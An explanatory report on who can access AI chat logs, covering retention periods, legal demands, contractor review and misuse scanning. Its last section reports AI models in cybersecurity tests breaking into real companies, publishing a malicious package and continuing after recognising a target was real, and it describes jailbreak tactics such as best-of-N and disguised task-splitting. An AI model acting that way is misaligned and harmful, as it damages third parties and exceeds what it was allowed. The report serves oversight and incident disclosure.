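# Who should be able to read AI conversation logs, and when

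## What AI conversation logs contain and who holds them

A conversation log is the stored record of an exchange with an AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It holds what the user typed, what the system answered, any files, any actions the system took and data about the account. The company that runs the service, called the provider, normally keeps a copy on its servers. Employers want to read that copy to check on work accounts, police want it as evidence, parties to a lawsuit want each other's records, and regulators and outside researchers want to know how the system behaves with real users. Courts and companies are now deciding who may read which logs, largely under rules that legislators wrote with email in mind.

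People share sensitive personal information in these logs. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 US users of ChatGPT and found that 47% had discussed their health with it, 35% their finances and 13% legal questions. About 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, which ranked them above email but below text messages and phone calls. Respondents used ChatGPT even though, on average, they doubted that their chats would stay private.

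### One stored conversation

An invented case shows what a log can contain. Maria works in the office of a logistics firm. One evening she opens ChatGPT on her phone and writes that a neurologist has diagnosed her with epilepsy and that her manager has put her back on night shifts. She asks whether losing sleep makes seizures more likely, and whether the manager can refuse to take her off nights. She uploads the neurologist's letter and a screenshot of the manager's messages. The chatbot looks up employment law on the web, answers both questions and drafts a letter to the personnel department.

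The visible part of the log consists of Maria's prompts and the chatbot's outputs, including any errors. The log also contains her uploads and the web search. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists other data the company collects, including the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment history, the IP address, browser and type of device, the date and time of each request, and a general location based on the IP address. A reader could therefore establish that Maria wrote from her home town at 11:40 p.m. on her own phone. The log also names her manager and neurologist, though nobody asked their permission.

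Chatbots typically give each conversation a title and its own web address. A title like "Epilepsy and night shifts" reveals most of what matters before anyone opens the chat. Chatbots can also store memories about the user. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saved memories, which the user has asked the chatbot to keep, from reference memories, which the provider's software infers from past chats. Maria's diagnosis could be stored as either. OpenAI lists conversations and memories as separate things to delete, so a user who wants to remove a fact may have to check both. Over months or years, memories build into a profile that a litigant can demand or a breach can expose. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* singles out this risk as increasingly urgent.

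Copies of a conversation often exist outside the provider's systems. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) describes recovering chat history from a user's computer even after deletion. Running a model on one's own machine, with no provider involved, still leaves a log. LM Studio, a program for running models this way, writes one file per session with every prompt and answer, and *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) calls that file the "crown jewel" for investigators. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* reports a dozen court cases over two years that cited chatbot transcripts. Many of the transcripts came from searches of users' own devices, including that of a Missouri man who agreed to let an officer look through his phone.

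### How an agent's log differs

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, such as a mail program, a browser or a command line. If Maria gives an agent access to her mailbox and tells it to sort out her shifts, the log records which messages it searched for, what it found, the email it sent to the personnel department and the appointment it moved.

Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined such a record in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw*. They installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine, saved an image of the disk after each action they carried out, and compared successive images to see which files had changed. The session transcript contained the most information. For every tool the agent used, it included the tool's name, the instructions passed to it, the result and the time. It could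 also include the model's written reasoning. Other files contained the agent's memory, its scheduled jobs and a list of the helper agents, or subagents, that it had started.

A log like this is easy to misread. Much of it never appeared on the user's screen, because with some models OpenClaw forwards only the final text and keeps the reasoning and tool details on disk. A fact in the log therefore doesn't prove that Maria knew it. The label "user" doesn't always mean a person either. When an agent hands work to a subagent, the agent's instructions appear under that label in the subagent's transcript, and a hurried investigator could attribute them to Maria. The logged reasoning may also be only a summary, because the providers of models like Claude and Gemini don't share the verbatim text.

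Running the agent again will not settle a dispute, because OpenClaw does not store the full text the model was given for each decision, and the same inputs can lead to different actions. Gruber and Hilgert suggest that investigators instead place each action on a spectrum: the user instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent began it unprompted, or its origin cannot be determined. Suppose Maria's agent mentioned epilepsy in its email to personnel. That looks like a derived action, and whether Maria counts as having disclosed her condition to her employer might depend on that classification.

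The study covers one version of one program, OpenClaw, running on Linux with the records on the user's own disk. An agent that runs on a provider's servers would leave more of its traces there. *FALC* (2026), a general model for forensic work on AI systems, lists much the same kinds of trace as the study, including tool interactions, stored memory and intermediate text that the user never sees.

### Who controls which log

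Data protection law separates the controller of personal data, who decides what happens to it, from the processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), which a newer version has replaced, Anthropic's role depended on how someone was using Claude rather than what they wrote. Anthropic was the controller when somebody used Claude for personal purposes, and a processor when an employer supplied the account or when another company's app ran on Claude.

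| Where Maria types | Who controls the log | Who processes it on the controller's behalf | Whose policy applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT account | OpenAI | OpenAI's vendors, such as hosting companies | OpenAI's privacy policy |
| ChatGPT account from her employer | The employer | OpenAI | The employer's agreement with OpenAI and its internal rules |
| Another company's app that runs on Claude | The app's developer | Anthropic | The developer's policy |

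OpenAI's privacy policy does not apply to work accounts, according to the company's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, and the organisation's administrators may be able to read, export, keep or delete the chats. Until late May 2026, under OpenAI's enterprise terms, only users themselves could view their conversations, according to a comparison of the old and new text by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI's *Managing data sharing and privacy in ChatGPT Business* explains that each user on the Business plan has a separate history and chooses what to share with colleagues by link.

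An employer's control over conversation logs also has limits. OpenAI (2026) tells all its business customers that they own their inputs and outputs, but it lets only those on its Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu plans control how long it keeps the data. OpenAI's usage policies still apply to work accounts.

An employer may gain access to an employee's personal account. If Maria opened her account with her work email address, OpenAI may tell her employer that the account exists. If her employer later verifies its web domain with OpenAI, its administrators may gain access to the account's contents.

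The arrangement in the third row of the table is the hardest for a user to see. Developers send text to a model through an API, an interface between programs, and the person typing may not know which company's model is answering. The developer and the provider may each keep a log. If their contract provides for zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing a request.

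### Four kinds of reading

Software first scans a conversation automatically and may attach a flag, which marks it as looking risky. If Maria had typed that she could strangle her manager, a scanner might well have flagged it, though no person would have learned of it at that point. The use of her words would still have changed. As Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, the provider is now processing them to find risks as well as to answer her.

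Human review means that a person reads the content. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, by Waldvogel and De Vynck, describes how OpenAI's software passes flagged chats to reviewers, who report the user to the police if they see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company would not tell Waldvogel and De Vynck how often this happens. A reviewer can see that Maria was venting, which a scanner may miss, but the reviewer, a stranger, also learns about her epilepsy.

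When a provider discloses a conversation log to a third party, that party holds a copy of all or part of it. Some disclosures go to police and courts, but many are commercial and automatic. Jazlan and colleagues opened accounts on 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each and recorded the network traffic. Seventeen sent information to at least one outside company, and fifteen sent the conversation's web address or identifier. Three of the smaller services sent readable text from both sides of the chat to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors saw. Claude sent its page title, which contained a keyword from the prompt, to Intercom, a customer-support vendor. Private chat modes cut this traffic substantially. OpenAI and Anthropic both told The Washington Post that they do not share conversations with third-party advertisers. The Intercom finding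 does not contradict this, because a support vendor is not an advertiser, but the statement does not rule out sharing with other third parties.

Once a log is published, anyone can read it. In August 2025 researchers discovered that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had inadvertently shared, and the search results exposed passport numbers, medical records and employment histories. Tran and colleagues report that eight months earlier the chatbot company WotNot had left more than 340,000 files of private chats on an unprotected cloud system. A provider cannot undo the exposure after strangers have copied a conversation from the open web.

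### Who wants the log, and how they get it

Providers use logs to run the service, improve their models and catch misuse, and OpenAI also uses them to choose ads for people on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI's vendors handle personal data for hosting, customer support and safety work. An employer may want to know whether staff are pasting trade secrets into a chatbot or, in Maria's case, what she is preparing against her manager. Parents who have linked a teenager's account to their own can get alerts about serious safety concerns. A company that buys a provider, or its remaining assets in a bankruptcy, may also acquire the data.

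Police and prosecutors look for evidence of intent. A search history shows a question, while a chat also shows its background and the exchange that followed. Waldvogel and De Vynck quote a passage that says "There's no guessing at what your thought process is". Litigants want similar evidence. Morgan Lewis' *Evolving Discovery Strategies for the AI Era* (2026) suggests that AI conversations could reveal employees asking whether an action would breach their contracts, and could show how somebody came to write a key document. If Maria sues, her employer's lawyers will want to see how she described her symptoms before anyone advised her. Regulators and outside investigators, who are least interested in Maria herself, want many logs so they can see how the system treats people in her position.

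Four legal terms recur in these demands.

- A subpoena is a demand for records. It usually needs no showing of probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the records hold evidence of a crime.
- A warrant is a judge's authorisation to search. In the United States the police must show probable cause and describe in particular what they are looking for, a condition that the digital-rights group EFF expects bulk demands for chat logs often to fail.
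- Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. For AI tools these include prompts, outputs and activity logs, according to K&L Gates' *Litigation Minute* (2026).
- Privilege is a rule that keeps certain confidential communications, such as those with a lawyer, out of evidence. In *United States v. Heppner* a federal judge refused it for a defendant's legal questions to Claude, chiefly because Claude is not an attorney, as *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* recounts.

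Nearly everything that made the chatbot useful to Maria also made her record easier to use against her. This is the central finding of the legal scholar Theodore Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (June 2026). Retention, memory, logging, personalisation and connected tools improve the product, but they also leave a record that others can preserve, search, demand and exploit. Christakis describes four ways a conversation can get out, and a single stored chat is exposed to all of them at once: the provider can refer it to the police unasked, the state can compel the provider to hand it over, a litigant can obtain it in discovery, or a breach can expose it.

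Christakis adds that the provider's retention choices and the user's habits protect a conversation, not a legal right. That is too strong for one of the four routes, since EFF maintains, and OpenAI acknowledges, that the Fourth Amendment already requires the US government to get a warrant before it compels a company to turn over private chats. The description does fit the other three, because the warrant rule doesn't protect Maria against a voluntary referral, a civil lawsuit or a thief. The list of routes is also incomplete. It leaves out an employer who controls the account, and an officer who simply asks for the phone, as one did with a man in Missouri.

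### A test for each transfer

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, offers one test of whether someone who can obtain a log should do so. Under this theory, a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Five elements describe any flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transfer, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal duty. Changing any of them creates a different flow, which needs its own justification.

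In Maria's chat, she is the sender and the main subject, and her manager and neurologist are also subjects. The recipient is the provider's model. She shares information about her health and work on the condition that it is used to answer her. If her employer reads the chat, the recipient has changed, and the theory requires a new justification. It also requires one if the provider uses the chat to choose an advertisement, because the condition has changed even though the company and the words are the same. Cheon and colleagues apply the theory to each step from conversation to police report and derive criteria for when a provider may make such a report.

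The weak point is the starting norm. Chatbot users lack the settled expectations that doctors and patients have about who hears what. Cheon and colleagues assume that a conversation serves only to produce a response and that any other use needs justifying. They acknowledge that this is a moral choice, not a norm they observed among users. Starting from the terms users accept when they sign up would allow far more uses.

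There is little evidence on what users expect, and it doesn't quite fit the theory. Tran and colleagues gave each respondent 30 short scenarios in which ChatGPT conversations went to an outside organisation, and varied seven features at random. Asking for consent beforehand, anonymising the chats and removing personal details each made a scenario more acceptable. Neither the recipient (a hospital, an insurer, a government agency or a big technology company) nor the purpose made a detectable difference. The effects they did detect were small. Leaving users uninformed, for example, lowered the rating by about four points on a scale that runs to 100. Even with a hospital as recipient and every safeguard in place, the estimated rating was only about 41. Perhaps people dislike all such sharing so much that the recipient makes little difference, a possibility the researchers raise themselves. The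 scenarios were also hypothetical, and none involved a court order, an emergency or an employer as the recipient.

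## Deciding how long to keep logs

The retention period, which is how long a provider keeps a log before deleting it, limits every later decision about access, because nobody can read a deleted log. If OpenAI has already deleted Maria's conversation about epilepsy when her employer's lawyers subpoena it, OpenAI will have nothing to hand over, though her phone may still hold a copy. But deletion also means that Maria loses her own record of what the chatbot told her about night shifts, and that OpenAI can no longer compare that conversation with later ones if somebody takes over her account.

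### Current periods at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI and Anthropic keep a personal user's ChatGPT and Claude chats until the user deletes them. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* give each company up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat from its systems. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini chats expire after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit.

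The usual period for text that developers send through an API is 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* commits the company to deleting API prompts and outputs within that time, and OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days. Some API features, such as stored conversations and uploaded files, hold data until the developer deletes it.

| Account | Ordinary chats | Deleted chats | Temporary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats |
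|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Until the user deletes them | Erased within 30 days | Up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
| Claude, personal | Until the user deletes them; de-identified training copies up to 5 years if the user allows training | Erased within 30 days | Excluded from training; no separate period stated | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 |
| Gemini, personal | 18 months by default | Erased, except chats a person has reviewed | 72 hours | Up to 3 years after human review |
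| ChatGPT, work | Until the user or the employer's retention policy removes them | Erased within 30 days | Up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
| Claude, work | Until the user deletes them | Erased within 30 days | 30 days | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days; some features until deleted | No general period | Not offered | Longer if the law or protection from harm requires it |
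| Claude API | Up to 30 days; some features longer | No general period | Not offered | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 |

A flag can affect how long a chat is kept more than any setting the user controls. Suppose Maria had told Claude that she could strangle her manager, and Anthropic's software had flagged the chat as a breach of its usage policy. Anthropic could then keep the chat for up to two years and the software's safety scores for up to seven. For the last five of those years, Anthropic could still see that a classifier had rated a chat as dangerous, but nobody could read the chat and see that she was venting.

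Users can also lengthen the period without realising it. Anthropic keeps the data that goes with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for five years. Google keeps feedback and the attached conversation for up to three years, disconnected from the account. Anthropic (2025) also introduced a five-year period for Claude users who agree to training, which applies to new chats and to old ones they resume.

### What a longer period exposes

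Once an account is older than the retention period, the number of stored conversations equals the number per day times the number of days the provider keeps them. Someone who has ten conversations a day has 300 in storage under a 30-day period and 18,250 under a five-year period, about 61 times as many. With Gemini, the same person would have roughly 5,475 under the 18-month default, or 30 if they used only its 72-hour temporary chats. A ChatGPT user who has ten conversations a day and never deletes any adds 3,650 a year indefinitely.

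A thief or a court order can reach everything stored at the time. The harm may grow faster than the number of stored chats, because a reader can combine them. One question about sleep reveals little about Maria, but five years of questions could show when her seizures began and how they affected her work. The five-year figure overstates the risk at Anthropic in one respect, because the training copies kept for years carry no direct identifiers and would be harder to find under her name. They might still identify her if the text describes her job, her illness and her manager.

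### What the privacy policies leave out

A user who wants to know these periods first has to find the right page. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues examined how well six US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) explain what they do with chats. They started from each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to collect any further policies shown there. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work.

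All six companies appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI had no general time limit. Meta's policy was to keep information "as long as we need it to provide our Products". The main privacy policies often omitted important facts, and the researchers needed six documents to piece together OpenAI's practices. None of the policies made clear whether or when the company separates chats from the user's identity before training on them.

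These findings are based on companies' written policies, not on access to their servers, so a gap in a policy does not prove that a company keeps logs longer than it should. "Indefinitely" also covers two different situations. OpenAI keeps a saved chat because the user has not deleted it, whereas a company that holds a chat for a safety investigation may do so against the user's wishes. The first is still a problem if most people never change the default settings, as King and colleagues argue. They point to Google, which stored search histories indefinitely until it adopted an 18-month default in 2020.

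### The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

Some business customers had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR). Maria cannot get this for her personal account. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that OpenAI's ZDR controls do not cover its consumer plans.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for approved partners. It designated both "Covered Models" and began keeping all their prompts and outputs for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the company's right to retain and review data from Covered Models supersedes any ZDR commitment. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned corporate security teams that they could not opt out.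 A company could keep its ZDR agreement only by staying on older models.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies keeping logs on the grounds that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A filter that checks each request and then discards it cannot detect the series. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites a larger case from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

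OpenAI accepted the same premise. Its head of product policy told Axios that somebody might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question alone could come from an ordinary engineer. This argument supports keeping data for some time, but not for 30 days in particular, because a best-of-N attack may be over within hours and a spy could spread questions over several months.

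By default, no Anthropic staff can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for instance after software flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud platform, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google.

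Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 within days while its lawyers reviewed the data retention rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026). Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explains the company's fear that an investigation of a flagged conversation could expose customer data or corporate details to a rival. Microsoft also made Fable 5 optional in Copilot and warned customers that the model's provider, not Microsoft, controls how retained data is handled.

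Banks, hospitals and law firms had further objections. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) says that storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That is too sweeping, because the GDPR allows storage that has a legal basis and lasts no longer than its purpose requires. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes more convincing practical difficulties. A company that lets another vendor hold its data has to notify its own customers and revise contracts. Many regulated firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer might not qualify.

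Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. That month OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which lets software look for misuse across conversations without provider staff reading them. On September 1 Anthropic announced a comparable system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready.

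The temporary exemption weakens Anthropic's claim that retention was essential. Anthropic had argued, among other things, that criminals steal enterprise customers' credentials and that these thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time. The exempted enterprises face the same risk. Anthropic may have thought they were less likely to misuse the model themselves, or it may have feared losing them to OpenAI. It's unclear from the announcement which mattered more.

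### The terms in force

Willing's headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention remains the default for Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the same three versions of Mythos. The company keeps their prompts and outputs for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless it needs them for a safety investigation or must keep them by law. Older Claude models remain available with zero data retention.

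An organisation with ZDR must normally turn on retention for a workspace, a separate area of its account, before it can use a Covered Model there. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that requests fail with an error message until an administrator turns retention on and accepts the contract clause. The change applies only to later requests, and the organisation's other workspaces keep ZDR.

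Eligible customers can still ask for the exemption on the three Fable models, but only for their own internal business applications and for a limited time. Some products built on Claude may pass this option on to their business customers. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, and its real-time classifiers check traffic even when the exemption applies. The intended replacement for the exemption is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic opened as a public beta in November.

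### Data that zero retention does not cover

Providers still keep some data from customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may store conversations to comply with the law or combat misuse. Its ZDR agreements also exclude beta products. OpenAI's version excludes features that depend on stored data, including stored conversations, uploaded files and batch jobs. Its servers may hold an encrypted cache of a prompt for up to 24 hours, and any outside service the model contacts follows its own retention policy.

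Under a provision called Safety Retention, OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep conversations that its classifiers flag and have people review them. This spares customers who have given no cause for concern, whereas Anthropic's June rule applied to everyone who used the model. But OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a malicious customer time to stop or move elsewhere.

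Customers cannot negotiate away the retention of suspected child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans images and files on upload, and if its classifier detects possible abuse material, it keeps the image for manual review even under ZDR. US law requires providers to report apparent abuse material, so they cannot delete it without reporting it.

### When a deletion promise fails

Pressing delete may not remove everything, even when the provider keeps its promise. If ChatGPT saved the neurologist's letter to Maria's file library, deleting the conversation leaves the letter there. OpenAI's 30-day promise also excludes chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Anthropic will not use a deleted chat in future training, but it does not remove the text from training runs already under way or models already trained.

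A legal hold is a duty to keep records that would otherwise be deleted, and it overrides the ordinary schedule. OpenAI was under a court order of this kind for part of 2025. If a hold stopped all deletion for a year, the person in the earlier example would go from 300 stored conversations to 3,950. They couldn't tell this from their settings, because a deleted chat disappears from view at once whether or not the provider has erased it.

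Deletion also can't protect chats that a thief has already copied. A short retention period still helps because it leaves fewer chats to steal, and it is the one safeguard that works even if every access control fails.

When a provider is sold, its logs can pass to a company that users never chose. Character.AI, a service for talking with AI companions, announced bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Its assets included users' conversations with their companions, which can be extremely intimate. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of these chats, according to TechSpot's November report *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

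In early December a buyer won the Character.AI platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, says that the service will keep running and that user data will move to the new owner. The company excluded the accounts and data of users under 18 from the transfer.

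## Reviewing logs for misuse and for misbehaving AI agents

Logs protect people only if software or a person examines them. Providers search logs for people who misuse a model and for AI agents that take actions nobody authorised. They have to examine what users wrote to find misuse, but they can often find misbehaving agents by examining records of their own tests, which contain no customer's secrets. Some of the best evidence for the value of logs comes from those tests.

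### From a flag to an appeal

Suppose Maria's chat includes a remark that she could strangle her manager. A classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to break a rule, scores the chat, and the provider's system flags it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real threats but also more remarks like Maria's. Some classifiers work while the model is answering. Anthropic says that a single turn flagged by the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against hacking is enough to end the session. Other classifiers run later on stored logs and can compare many requests. The ability to make these comparisons is Anthropic's main argument for its 30-day rule.

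The provider then assigns the flagged chat to a reviewer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a small team, trained on the company's usage policies, that receives chats in which a user seems to be planning to harm others.

The reviewer has to read more than the flagged sentence, because only the rest of the chat shows that Maria was venting and not planning.

After reading, the reviewer can close the case, warn the user, ban the account or pass the chat on for a possible report to the police. The system should record that somebody opened the chat, as Anthropic's does for the business data it retains. Anthropic also offers eligible organisations encryption keys that they manage themselves and audit logs of access. Maria could not use either on a personal account.

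A user who loses an account can appeal to the provider, usually through an online form. A successful appeal can restore the account, but it can't undo the fact that a reviewer read the user's conversations. If the reviewer closes Maria's case without acting on it, she has no decision to contest and may never learn that anyone read her logs. The access record is then the main check on the reviewer, and it only works if someone other than the reviewer audits it.

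### Contractors and the September 2026 lawsuit

People may read a chat even if it doesn't look dangerous. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to show that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the chatbot's replies. The aim is to improve the model, for example by teaching it to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their chats.

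The contractors do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes reveals earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may live (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI first runs the text through a model called Privacy Filter, which the company says can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. In Maria's case, it might delete her name but leave in the logistics firm, the change to night shifts and the new diagnosis of epilepsy, which would be enough for a colleague to recognise her.

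Anthropic also has people review conversations to improve its models. It told Cox that it does this for users who switch the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users in a notice that people review some saved chats. OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it tells users about human readers, but it pointed to a help page after the article came out.

That delay could matter legally in Europe. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must tell people about the recipients of their data when it collects the data. The duty applies even if the recipient cannot identify anyone, so hiding usernames from contractors would not remove it. The ruling leaves open whether a help page is sufficient notice.

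In September 2026 two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI, hoping to represent other users too in a class action. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that they allege OpenAI misled them about privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. Cox's reporting supports the claim that outsiders read chats, though it gives no total. A total in the millions is plausible, since if 300 contractors each read 50 conversations a day, they would pass one million in 67 working days.

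OpenAI may respond with an argument it made in August in a different suit, in which a user claimed that the company had disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that its policies "expressly inform users" that it may disclose prompts to third parties, and that she had consented to those policies. This defence looks weaker against the contractor claim, because somebody who accepts a clause about third parties may be thinking of a hosting company that stores the text, not a person paid to read it.

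### How many innocent chats a scanner flags

Dangerous conversations are so rare that even a very accurate misuse scanner flags mostly innocent ones, and better reviewers cannot solve this problem.

If 1,000 out of a billion conversations are dangerous, a scanner that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 990 dangerous conversations and 999,999 innocent ones. Only about one flag in a thousand would be right. Reading all the flagged conversations at three minutes each would take about 50,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 28 people.

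We can add a second filter, perhaps a slower and more capable model that reads the whole chat, and assume it passes on 95% of the dangerous conversations it receives and 1% of the innocent ones.

| Stage (all figures assumed) | Dangerous chats remaining | Innocent chats remaining | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the scanner | 990 | About 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
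| After the second filter | About 940 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 12 |

The second filter keeps human reviewers from reading the conversations of about 990,000 innocent people and cuts the reading time to about 550 hours. It also discards about 50 dangerous conversations that the scanner had caught, which raises the number missed from 10 to about 60. A provider could loosen the filter to recover some of these, but reviewers would then read more innocent people's conversations.

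The 1% figure may be too low. The scanner has already wrongly flagged every innocent chat that reaches the second filter, and the filter may make the same mistakes. If it passed 20% of them, people would read 200,000 innocent chats. Relying on a better scanner alone would be even harder, because its false-flag rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million for half its flags to be correct.

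False flags also affect some people more than others, such as novelists, nurses and security testers, who write about violence, overdoses and break-ins for ordinary reasons. Anthropic doesn't run its hacking classifiers during cybersecurity tests because they flag so much of the work, and a customer who tests networks for a living would presumably have the same trouble.

### Misuse that providers found through logs

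Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one of the clearest cases for reviewing logs. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious activity and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers had split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless individually and told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm, so a reviewer who saw only one request might well have believed them.

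Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Both cases support Anthropic's argument for comparing requests over time.

It is harder to judge how well review works in general. A provider chooses which cases to publish, and nobody can count the attacks it missed. Anthropic published conclusions about the espionage campaign, not the underlying logs, so outsiders have to rely on its account of who the attackers were. The reports also omit how many innocent conversations people read for each attacker they caught, which is the figure that matters most to somebody like Maria. In both 2025 cases, the attackers had broken into some of their targets before Anthropic stopped them.

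### The incidents Anthropic reported on July 30, 2026

The strongest evidence that reviewing logs can catch agents acting without authority comes from a search of old test records. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic started checking its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company halted all such tests on the first day of the review and had found three incidents by the second.

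In each incident, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when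 it concluded that the target was real.

Without stored records, Anthropic might never have learned of the intrusions. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed them when Anthropic made contact, and it was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic used the records to find the organisations, reconstruct what each model had done and rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts.

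But the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and nobody examined the record of it properly for about three months. Anthropic concedes that monitoring the logs in real time or checking the internet connections before the tests began would have exposed the problem sooner. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so there was time to intervene.

The July search was also incomplete because the AI agent it relied on to look through the transcripts missed a set of runs with internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in those runs while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

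The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of subagents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first scan flagged 1.9% of the transcripts. At that rate, a billion conversations would produce 19 million flags, which only software could review.

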